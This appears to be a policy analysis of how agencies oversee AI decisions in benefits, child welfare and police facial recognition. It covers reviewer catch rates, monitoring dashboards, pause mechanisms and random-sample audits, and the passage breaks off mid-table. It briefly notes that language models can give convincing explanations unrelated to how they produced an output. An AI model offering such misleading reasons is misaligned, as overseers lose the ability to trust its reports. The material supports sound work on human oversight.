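| Share of drafts wrong | Wrong decisions with no review | After six-minute checks | After thirty-minute checks | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 590 | 290 | 9% |
| 3% | 300 | 247 | 157 | 32% |
| 1% | 100 | 149 | 119 | 99% |

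At a 1% error rate, even the thirty-minute check adds more errors than it removes, because reviewers can introduce errors into 9,900 correct drafts and have only 100 wrong ones to fix. An office that buys a better system and keeps the old review procedure could end up with more errors than the system makes alone. It can avoid this by lowering the false-correction rate, for instance by having a second official confirm each change before it takes effect. That would add little work, since reviewers change few drafts.

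The formula counts all errors equally, but an office may consider wrongful denials worse than wrongful grants. Such an office could reasonably accept more errors in total if reviewers' mistakes mostly favour claimants. To check this, it would need to record whether each change a reviewer makes is for or against the claimant.

An average catch rate can also mislead when errors share a cause. If a single faulty rule produced all 300 wrong drafts, a reviewer who knows the correct rule may catch nearly all the errors in their queue, while a colleague who misreads it the same way may catch none. The average could still be 50%, but almost all the wrong decisions would come from reviewers who misread the rule.

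### How often reviewers catch errors

The formula requires a catch rate, which research on real public decisions rarely provides. Some of the best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible child maltreatment needs an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. The riskiest cases also carried a "mandatory screen-in" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. A technical fault then caused errors in some of the data behind the scores, partly by returning zeros where the records held other values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals with the scores they saw and the scores the tool should have displayed.

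Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the score understated and around 30% of the others. Investigators' later decisions suggest the workers chose well. After a visit, the agency opened a case for more than half of the understated group and for 15% of the others.

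These figures show that the workers did not follow the tool blindly, but they don't translate directly into a catch rate. The corrected score is only a prediction, and a family with a wrong label may have needed a visit for another reason. Many of the miscalculations were also small. The study is retrospective, so it cannot isolate what helped the workers, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point to their continued access to the original administrative records, which still held the correct data. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An official who has only approved AI drafts may not have that skill.

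A later field trial in another US county found a benefit for children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose which reported families would come with a similar score (N = 4,681). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss the reports and decide which families to investigate. Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams could consult the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their discussion notes suggest that it freed them from searching through family history and drew attention to facts that the algorithm lacked, such as a recent change in the household.

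Grimon and Mills also estimate that the workers with the tool would outperform the algorithm alone. This estimate is less certain because they calculated it rather than testing it directly. The trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm alone made the decisions, since that was legally and practically impossible.

The tool in both counties was a statistical model that produced a score, so the results are already somewhat dated as evidence about AI. The workers also had to make a decision themselves, with the score to help them, whereas an official given a finished letter can complete the task by agreeing. The results support giving officials AI advice more than they support having officials approve AI drafts.

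Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and a further study with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result. Because the studies compared two kinds of advice, they do not show that civil servants catch an algorithm's errors, although the findings are often summarised as showing no automation bias.

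One of the earlier experiments also found that people were more willing to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, that alertness could fade. If reviewers follow negative predictions more readily for some groups of claimants, an average catch rate may hide a lower one for those groups.

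Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner on pictures without a tool when tools were rare.

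*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argued that many of these misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct their responses. Professionals are also affected: *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reported that specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common.

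The office should not apply these percentages to its own reviewers, because reading a benefits file differs from searching a picture. But its reviewers work under similar conditions, in that errors are rare. An official who makes 60 six-minute checks a day sees about two wrong drafts daily, while one who makes 12 thirty-minute checks a day sees about one every three days. After a week of correct letters, a quick glance will seem sufficient, and for most letters it will be.

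Recent evidence on generative AI is more limited. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance, mentions a randomized trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions. To judge whether approval works, an agency also needs to know what caseworkers do when the AI is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the ratings. The experts agreed less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, and they detected larger errors more often, catching 29% of those that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A benefits office whose officials caught 29% of wrong drafts would finish with 310 wrong decisions, ten more than with no review.

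Even researchers who model review in detail have to assume what share of errors reviewers correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates review in the US food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. Its reviewers have an advantage over the office's, because four in five of the flags they check are real errors. If the office's reviewers caught 60% of errors in the thirty-minute check instead of 80%, the office would have 217 wrong decisions left instead of 157. An office can narrow this range only by measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch, for instance by planting some.

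### Whether real review cancels the time saved

A more basic objection comes from research on policing. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that for many tasks an agency cannot both save time with general-purpose AI and give its output real human review. General-purpose AI here means systems built on large language models, which will attempt any task that someone can describe in words.

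Relins and Birks compare general-purpose AI with older, narrow tools such as risk scores. A narrow tool does one technical task with a known error rate, and the official adds context and makes the decision without having to check the tool's workings. General-purpose AI instead produces the analysis that the official would have written, such as a summary of evidence or an assessment of a case. To find an error in it, the official must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. In the first case the official didn't need the AI, and in the second the official repeats the work it was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore call it incoherent to promise both that officials will catch the AI's errors and that the AI will save them work.

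They add that the AI's own explanation gives a reviewer little help, because a language model can write a convincing reason that has little to do with how it produced the output. They also cite experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If the benefits office's drafts come with a fluent paragraph of reasons, officials should check those reasons too, and not treat them as evidence that the draft is right.

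The argument is strongest for errors of omission. A police officer who reads an AI summary of 40 witness statements cannot tell what the summary left out without reading the statements. The social worker in *Fault Lines* may well have spotted that the summary was wrong because she already knew the case, and Relins and Birks think the AI adds least in that situation.

But checking an output often takes less work than producing it, contrary to what the argument assumes. Confirming that a payslip shows $1,840 takes a few seconds once someone has found the payslip, and finding it may have been most of the work. Unlike many police summaries, a benefits decision also has a fairly settled standard of correctness, because law and policy determine which facts matter and what follows from them. An official can check income, household size and the rule that applies without rewriting the letter.

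Suppose an official takes one hour to decide a claim without AI. The thirty-minute check then halves the work and still catches 80% of the errors. If the unaided decision takes 40 minutes, the same check saves a quarter of the time, and if it takes 30 minutes, the check saves nothing. An agency can therefore save time and still review claims properly, but the more thorough the review, the less time it saves. An agency counts the same hours twice if it claims the full drafting time as saved and also promises that officials will examine every case properly.

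Relins and Birks could reply that the thirty-minute check saves time mainly because it doesn't include a search for omissions, and that seems right. Checking the facts in the draft may be enough when a missing fact rarely changes the result. The official should read the whole record if omissions often change the result, as in assessments of disability or of a child's safety, and the agency should then expect to save little time. Relins and Birks go further and recommend pausing operational use in policing until better methods of evaluation exist.

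### Improving the check

To keep officials from leaning on an AI draft, an agency can require them to read the record and write down their own decision before they open the draft. If the two disagree, the official looks at the case again. This method can also catch omissions in the draft, because the official has worked from the record.

The evidence for having reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's is mostly indirect. The Allegheny workers, who resisted many wrong scores, had their own view of the records and knew how to decide without the tool. In *EduPanel*, experts who saw the AI's rating after giving their own revised theirs in only 21% of cases where the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. This suggests a possible drawback, because people who have committed to an answer may resist a good draft almost as firmly as a bad one, which would raise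 the rate of false corrections.

Judging each case before seeing the AI's draft also takes up most of the time the AI was meant to save. A quicker method is for the official to enter only the facts that determine the result, such as monthly income and household size, before the draft appears. The software can then flag any differences from the figures in the draft. Warning officials to be careful would take even less time but would probably be less effective. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research on AI reviewers in which a warning to disregard an earlier score failed to remove its influence. In another study it cites, on AI review of software code, removing misleading information restored the reviewers' ability to find errors.

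Another approach is to make checking quicker by citing sources, with each figure in the draft linked to the line in the record that supports it. In the experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where it never looked at such a line. The reviewer was an AI model whose instructions set out the burden of checking, so the results are weak evidence of how often officials would look. They do suggest that opening the source matters more than rereading the draft.

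Links help an official check what the draft contains, but an official who follows only the links will never open a document that the AI ignored. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar worry about the Allegheny tool. If it had displayed the data behind its score, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped consulting the original records. The benefits office could reduce this risk by listing every document in the file beside the draft and marking those the draft does not cite, so that an unread doctor's letter would at least be visible.

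Limiting the length of the queue protects the time reviewers have for each case. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they used what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops were about interface design and did not measure how many errors participants caught, but they show how people experience full approval when the volume is too high.

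A limit on daily checks works only if the agency hires enough reviewers to clear the queue within it. Assuming 20 working days a month, the benefits office could cap each reviewer at 12 thirty-minute checks a day, but it would need 42 reviewers to clear 10,000 drafts in a month. With 20 reviewers, it would clear 4,800 and leave 5,200 claimants waiting, and a late decision can harm someone with no other income as much as a wrong one.

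Extra time doesn't guarantee attention either. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that making people wait before responding did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether having two people search the same image helps.

Becker and colleagues had more success with known targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. The students detected more targets in these displays when the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and told them afterwards where it was. They also searched for longer before deciding that a display had no target. Later experiments found that the benefit depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones. A benefits office that plants wrong income figures among its drafts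 may therefore help officials find wrong income figures without helping them notice a missing supplement.

Citing sources is the easiest of these remedies to justify for the benefits office, because it makes checking faster and adds no work for reviewers. Judging first is worth the extra time where harm is irreversible or omissions are common. A cap on the queue makes sense as a condition for either, because an official with six minutes per draft cannot form an independent view or open many sources. If the office cannot afford the staff that a realistic cap requires, having officials review and sign all 10,000 drafts anyway would prevent perhaps 53 errors. The office could instead spend the same 1,000 hours checking 2,000 drafts of its choice for 30 minutes each.

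## Monitoring the system in real time

Real-time monitoring takes far fewer people than signing 10,000 drafts, but nobody looks at most of the outputs before they take effect.

Real-time monitoring covers two jobs. An analyst may watch data for the whole system, such as the number of decisions, the share of denials, failures and access logs. Gaube and colleagues point out that this can reveal problems that no single case shows, such as unfairness between groups. Or an operator may judge each alert as it arrives and decide within minutes how to respond. Both jobs follow the same steps.

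| Step | Watching totals in the benefits office | Judging live alerts in police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Share of claims denied today | Similarity between a passing face and a photograph on a watchlist |
| Threshold | Below 14.6% or above 25.4% | A minimum similarity score |
| Alert | Message to the analyst on duty | Possible match sent to an officer |
| Human decision | Is the system at fault? | Is this the same person, and should officers stop them? |
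| Pause or fallback | Hold the letters and have officials decide claims | Let the person walk on, or end the operation |

### Watching totals

A sudden fall in claim volume may mean that claims are stuck before they reach the system. A rise in failures, such as documents the software cannot read, may follow a change to a form. Access logs can show an account opening files it has no reason to open, or a change to an eligibility rule that nobody approved. The denial rate is closer to what claimants experience, but it normally varies from day to day, so the analyst needs a way to tell a fault from ordinary variation.

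A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, does this by plotting each day's figure against limits that chance alone should rarely cross. Suppose the benefits office spreads its 10,000 decisions over 20 working days, which makes 500 a day, and usually denies 20% of claims. If the claims are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the daily denial rate is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points

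Three standard deviations are 5.4 points, so the limits are 14.6% and 25.4%. The office expects 100 denials a day and investigates if there are 127 or more, or 73 or fewer. Chance alone would put the denial rate outside these limits on about three days in a thousand, or less than once a year.

If a faulty update pushes the denial rate to 30%, the office will issue about 150 denials a day, and the chart has a 99% chance of showing the problem the same day. If the rate drifts to 22%, the office will issue only ten extra denials a day, and the chance of an alert on any one day is about 4%. The office would then wait an average of about 25 working days for an alert, and would issue about 250 extra denials in that time.

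Totals over longer periods vary less, so a monthly chart can detect a smaller change.

| Chart period | Decisions | Limits | Chance of an alert in the first period at 30% | Chance at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 14.6% to 25.4% | 99% | 4% |
| Week | 2,500 | 17.6% to 22.4% | Over 99% | 31% |
| Month | 10,000 | 18.8% to 21.2% | Over 99% | 97% |

The monthly chart would almost certainly show the drift, but only after a month of letters. The office could instead narrow the daily limits to two standard deviations, or 16.4% and 23.6%. It would then detect the drift in about five days on average, but would also get a false alarm about once a month. That seems acceptable if an alert only leads someone to read a few dozen files, but not if it stops the whole system. An office could use both sets of limits, starting an inquiry when a result falls outside the narrow ones and holding letters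 when it falls outside the wide ones.

The overall denial rate can also hide a fault that affects a small group. If self-employed people make 5% of claims, the office handles about 25 of their claims a day and usually denies five. If a fault caused all 25 to be denied, the overall rate would rise only to 24%, which is inside the three-standard-deviation limits. A separate chart for self-employed claimants would show the fault at once, since its upper limit would be 44%. But 20 separate charts would produce about one false alarm a month.

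These charts detect change, but they don't show whether a decision is right. If the system has misread the same kind of payslip since its first day, those errors are already part of the usual 20% denial rate. Wrongful denials and wrongful grants can also cancel out. The office's 300 wrong drafts a month, or 15 a day, would not move the denial rate if they were evenly split between the two. Conversely, a real change in who applies can push the rate to 30% while every decision is correct. After an alert, the analyst therefore has to check for recent software changes and compare some of the new denials with their files.

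### Judging live alerts

British police officers who use live facial recognition have to judge alerts under time pressure. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses the technology more than any other UK force, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical report by a Green Party member of the London Assembly. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software converts each face into numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, an officer receives an alert, reviews the match and decides whether to approach the person.

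The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes two alerts during an operation in Victoria, central London. After the first alert reached an officer in the control van, colleagues on the street briefly questioned a man and let him go. The police said later that he was on the watchlist because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, a second alert led to an arrest. Each time, the officers had to judge whether they had the right person and what to do about it.

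In early trials, officers often got the first judgment wrong. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of Essex University observed six of the force's test operations and analysed 42 alerts for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Officers rejected 16 alerts as not credible and tried to act on 26, but four of those people disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 had been misidentified. Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers caught at best 53% of false alerts (16 of 30) before making a stop.

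The technology now produces far fewer false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists results for each operation. Those from 6 January to 7 September add up to about 2,435 alerts and 1,266 arrests. The force confirmed 13 of the alerts as false, or roughly one in 190, and counted about 40 others as true without confirmation.

The force usually publicises a much smaller figure. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% for September 2024 to September 2025, or ten false alerts among more than three million faces. That rate measures the risk to a passer-by. An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. That share is about one in 190, which is low enough for officers to stop expecting false alerts.

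Officers did not stop four of the ten people in those false alerts, and they spoke to the other six for under five minutes each and arrested none of them. Officers may therefore have caught at most four of the ten errors by visual check and the rest by talking to the person in the street. Ten cases are too few to estimate a catch rate, but a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, showed the same pattern. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and officers recognised the only false alert after they had stopped the person, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026).

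A check made after the stop burdens the person stopped. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's summary in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Garbett reports that they held him for 30 minutes, until he showed them a photograph of his passport. Automation bias may have contributed, but the brothers' resemblance may have too. A visual check adds little protection when the same resemblance can mislead both the software and the officer.

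BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people in the false alerts of 2024–25 were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the racial makeup of the people who passed the cameras and of those on the watchlists. If each false alert had an even chance of involving a Black person, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 5% of the time, but with a one-in-five chance this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The force would need to publish how the false alerts compare with the makeup of both groups for outsiders to judge its answer.

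The official counts also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert, and nobody can count them from the alerts alone. The force used a threshold of 0.64 throughout the 2026 operations. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but let more wanted people pass. A correct match also doesn't mean that a stop was worthwhile. Garbett reports that in 2025 the technology led to 1,130 arrests and to 925 stops with no further action. Some of those stops may have confirmed that a person was obeying a court order. The force would consider that useful, though the person stopped might disagree.

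Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy and lost in April 2026. The High Court found that the policy sufficiently limits officers' discretion over where, why and against whom they use the technology. The court did not assess how well officers judge alerts. The UK's data protection regulator later found that the force did not refresh its training on live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Without those records, the force would struggle to show that everyone who judges alerts has current training, though the regulator rated its data protection arrangements as "reasonable" overall.

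### How long people can keep watch

People get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth first measured it in experiments prompted by wartime radar operators, who seemed to miss more targets late in a watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial once a second and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. The pointer made 12 double jumps in each half hour of a two-hour session. People missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one.

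Mackworth kept the number of signals constant, so their rarity cannot explain this decline the way it explained the misses in luggage searches. He also found that people largely avoided the decline if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if someone told them after each signal whether they had caught it.

His task was far duller than most office work, so the percentages don't apply there. But an analyst who watches a dashboard where nothing happens for weeks has a somewhat similar job. The office should let software compare the figures with their limits and alert the analyst when one crosses its limit. If somebody has to watch continuously, short shifts are a sensible precaution.

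Automated alerts mean staff don't have to watch constantly, but when alerts are rare, staff can get little practice at judging them. In a six-month trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Officers in such a trial get almost no experience of telling a true match from a false one. An agency with so few alerts could run drills with planted ones, which would also give its staff the feedback that helped Mackworth's watchers.

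### Fail-safes and the power to pause

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for suspending high-impact AI that performs inadequately until they have fixed it. They must also give the AI a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, when this is practicable and consistent with existing agency practices. The memorandum does not define "fail-safe", but the term normally means a safe condition a system falls back to when something goes wrong. For someone already on benefits, that would probably mean payments continue until an official has looked at the case.

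A footnote covers AI safety mechanisms that must act immediately to prevent harm. The agency need not require a person to authorise each activation, but it must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate. For example, people could set the conditions for activation in advance, test the mechanism regularly and examine every activation afterwards. An agency could hardly rely on this footnote to send benefits denials faster, because a denial does not prevent immediate harm.

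The benefits office could, however, use an automatic mechanism to stop its own system. Its value would depend on when the office sends its letters. On a day when the denial rate jumps to 30%, the 127th denial comes after about 420 of the 500 decisions. If the software sends each letter immediately, an automatic stop at that point holds back only the last 23 or so of the 150 denials. If all letters wait until the next morning, the office can hold all 150 before they cause harm.

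The office also needs a fallback that its staff can manage when the AI is paused. If an official needs an hour to decide a claim without AI and has six review hours a day, deciding 500 claims a day takes 84 officials. Nine reviewers are enough to check every AI draft for six minutes, but without AI they could decide only 54 claims a day. Each day of a complete pause would add 446 claims to the backlog, which gives managers a strong reason to leave a doubtful system running.

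A partial pause is easier to sustain. The office could keep issuing grants and hold only the denials. Its nine reviewers could check 108 of the 150 daily denials, at thirty minutes each, so the backlog would grow by 42 a day instead of 446. This works only if the fault produces wrongful denials and not wrongful grants, so the analyst should read some grants before choosing a partial pause. The analyst also needs written authority to order a pause without first getting a director's approval, and the office should decide beforehand what evidence it will require before restarting.

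An outside body can also have the power to pause an agency's system. The UK government plans a law on police facial recognition and an independent body able to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Such a body has less reason than the police to keep a system running, but it will usually learn of a fault later than the officers who receive the alerts. Operators therefore still need the power to order a pause.

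### Monitoring instead of a human in the loop

Some officials want to replace human approval with monitoring because they no longer have the staff for approval. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He said cutbacks had left the department without the resources or contract support to do it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would have AI tools do the work and report back to staff.

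Rojas wants AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to have "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them run without a person involved only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a buffer zone between its internal systems and outside ones. The agency would also have to monitor its networks and tools continuously and apply zero-trust principles, under which no user or program gets access just for being inside the network.

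Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), took the opposite view at the same event. Will reports that he favours humans in the loop and considers AI a real threat to security. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, in that whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences. His reported remarks concern responsibility and security more than whether a human reviewer would catch the errors.

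Rojas has a point about resources. Quick checks of every draft would remove few of the benefits office's errors, so an agency with too few reviewers gains little by having them check everything. Restricting an agent's privileges, for example by preventing it from issuing payments, also limits the damage it can do even when the person monitoring it is too tired to notice a mistake.

An agency that is short of staff must still provide suitable oversight for a high-impact use. An agency that relies on monitoring must show that the monitoring suits the risk, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

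Rojas's conditions would not be enough for benefits decisions, because they concern what an agent can reach and do on a network. Continuous monitoring could reveal an agent that opened files outside its caseload or tried to change an eligibility rule. But an agent that misreads a payslip and drafts a wrongful denial stays within its permissions, and its log looks normal. In the benefits office, 15 wrong drafts a day could become final while the denial rate stayed at 20% and the software reported no failures. To find them, someone would have to open files that monitoring had not flagged.

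## Reviewing a random sample of outputs

In randomized review, officials review files that nothing has flagged. Suppose 300 of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly drafts are wrong, and the office reviews 300 drafts chosen at random. It will correct only a handful of the wrong drafts, but it can estimate how many there are and find out what causes the errors.

### The procedure

The office first defines the population, the full set of outputs it wants to learn about. It then needs a list of every output in the population, called a sampling frame. A list taken from the log of posted letters omits drafts stuck in a queue, so the office learns nothing about them. The office also has to decide what counts as one item. In US unemployment insurance, reviewers sample weekly payments, so someone who claims for 20 weeks is about 20 times as likely to be selected as someone who claims for one. The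 U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* warns that estimates about claimants can be biased unless analysts correct for this.

The federal rules for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, are a good model for drawing the sample. *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires states to give every household subject to review an "equal or known chance" of selection. It recommends taking every kth case after a random start. To draw about 300 drafts from 10,000, the benefits office would pick a random number from 1 to 33, start with that draft and take every 33rd one after it. The rule also forbids substitutions, so a state can't swap a file that is hard to find for an easier one, because the hard-to-find files may contain more of the errors.

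The reviewer then decides each sampled case under the full legal standard, which covers the result and the reasons and notices the letter must contain. Where possible, the reviewer decides before opening the AI's draft. Doing this was too slow for 10,000 drafts but is feasible for a sample. At one hour per claim, 300 claims take 300 hours, or the time of two and a half reviewers.

SNAP reviewers can see what the state decided, but they must verify every element of eligibility themselves. Under eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases*, they normally interview the household in person, and they contact sources such as banks when the household's documents are inadequate. They then compare the benefit they calculated with the one the state authorised. This can expose an error in the record itself, such as an outdated wage figure.

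Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose nine drafts in a sample of 300 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong drafts but also wrongly fault 1% of the right ones. They will report about ten errors, of which seven are real. The total is close to nine only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If only 1% of drafts were wrong, the same reviewers would report an error rate of 1.8%. A second official should therefore decide every case in which the reviewer faulted the draft, and recheck some of those in which the reviewer accepted it. In SNAP, eCFR provides for federal staff to review case records to determine whether the states' own findings are accurate.

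After estimating the error rate, the office looks for causes. Unemployment investigators record what caused each error, who was responsible and at what point in the process it was detected. Suppose one faulty rule, which ignores a childcare allowance, produced 200 of the benefits office's 300 wrong drafts. About six of the nine wrong drafts in the sample would share that cause. The office could then search all its cases for households with childcare costs, reopen them and correct the other 194. The remaining 100 errors have nothing in common, so the office would find only about three of them through the sample.

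### Why a spot check is not enough

A random sample differs from the population only by chance, and the office can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. It cannot do this for a convenience spot check, in which a supervisor picks whatever files are at hand.

Suppose 8,000 of the monthly drafts concern simple households, and 120 of these (1.5%) are wrong. The other 2,000 concern complex households, and 180 of these (9%) are wrong. A supervisor who picks short files to get through more of them will find an error rate of about 1.5%, half the true figure of 3%. Reading 3,000 short files instead of 300 would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at about 1.5%. A supervisor who picks the hardest files will find 9% and may conclude that the system is failing. Either check can still find useful errors, but neither can show what share of all drafts are wrong.

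### How much a sample of 300 can show

A random sample of 300 drafts will contain about nine wrong ones. Nine errors give an estimated error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%. If the office repeated the exercise many times, at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The office could therefore estimate that it issues between 140 and 560 wrong drafts a month.

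To narrow the range, the office needs a larger sample. If p is the expected share of wrong drafts and d is the margin of error it will accept, the sample size for 95% confidence is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p at 0.03 and d at 0.01, this gives 1,118, so estimating a 3% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 cases. The office could manage with about 1,000, because that is a noticeable part of a population of only 10,000. At an hour each, 1,100 cases would take more time than a six-minute check of every draft. The office could instead combine four monthly samples of 300, if the system doesn't change much in the meantime.

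A sample can also reveal a specific defect. If a defect affects a share q of all cases, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an affected case if a defect affects 1% of cases. A defect that affects one case in 1,000 would still harm ten claimants a month, but the sample has only a 26% chance of including an affected case. The reviewer must also notice the error. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, the chances of finding the two defects fall to 91% and 21%.

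If reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain no errors only about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the sample size. After a clean sample of 300, there could therefore still be nearly 100 wrong drafts a month.

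| Sample size | Wrong drafts expected at 3% | 95% interval if that many turn up | Chance of including a 1% defect | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 defect | Upper limit if no errors turn up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.4% to 5.6% | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,100 | 33 | 2.1% to 4.2% | Over 99% | 67% | 0.3% |
| 3,600 (300 a month for a year) | 108 | 2.5% to 3.6% | Over 99% | 97% | 0.1% |

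These figures barely depend on the size of the population. A sample of 300 is almost as informative about a million decisions as about 10,000. A policy of reviewing 5% of decisions therefore makes little statistical sense. An office with 400 decisions would read 20 files, too few to learn much, and an office with a million would read 50,000, far more than it needs.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

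A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 60 complex households, although such households account for most of the errors. In stratified sampling, the office divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It can then take more cases from groups that are small or that it considers risky.

| Group | Drafts a month | Wrong drafts | Drafts sampled | Wrong drafts expected in sample | Drafts each sampled one represents |
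|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple households | 8,000 | 120 | 150 | 2 or 3 | 53 |
| Complex households | 2,000 | 180 | 150 | 13 or 14 | 13 |

To estimate the overall error rate, the office has to weight each result by the number of drafts it represents. On average, this gives the correct figure of 3%. Dividing the errors by 300 without weighting would give about 5%.

In this example, stratifying reduces the overall margin of error only from 1.9 points to 1.8. The office mainly gains a more precise estimate for complex households, where the margin falls from about 7 points with 60 cases to under 5 with 150.

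### The VA's automated death benefits

In April 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a stratified review of a government system that decides benefit claims. The claims are for a monthly payment to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their military service. The software extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and applies fixed rules. If a claim passes every rule, the software can grant it, authorise payment and produce the letter without human involvement. Staff handle the claims it can't grant.

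The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors started with 8,488 automated grants and estimated that about 8,100 were within scope. Early tests had suggested that mistakes were more common when high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, so the auditors sampled those cases separately. They drew 80 decisions from the 1,003 in that group and 80 from the other 7,485. Each sampled decision represented about 13 decisions in the first group and 94 in the second.

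| Problem | Decisions affected, out of 160 sampled | Best estimate for all grants in scope | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
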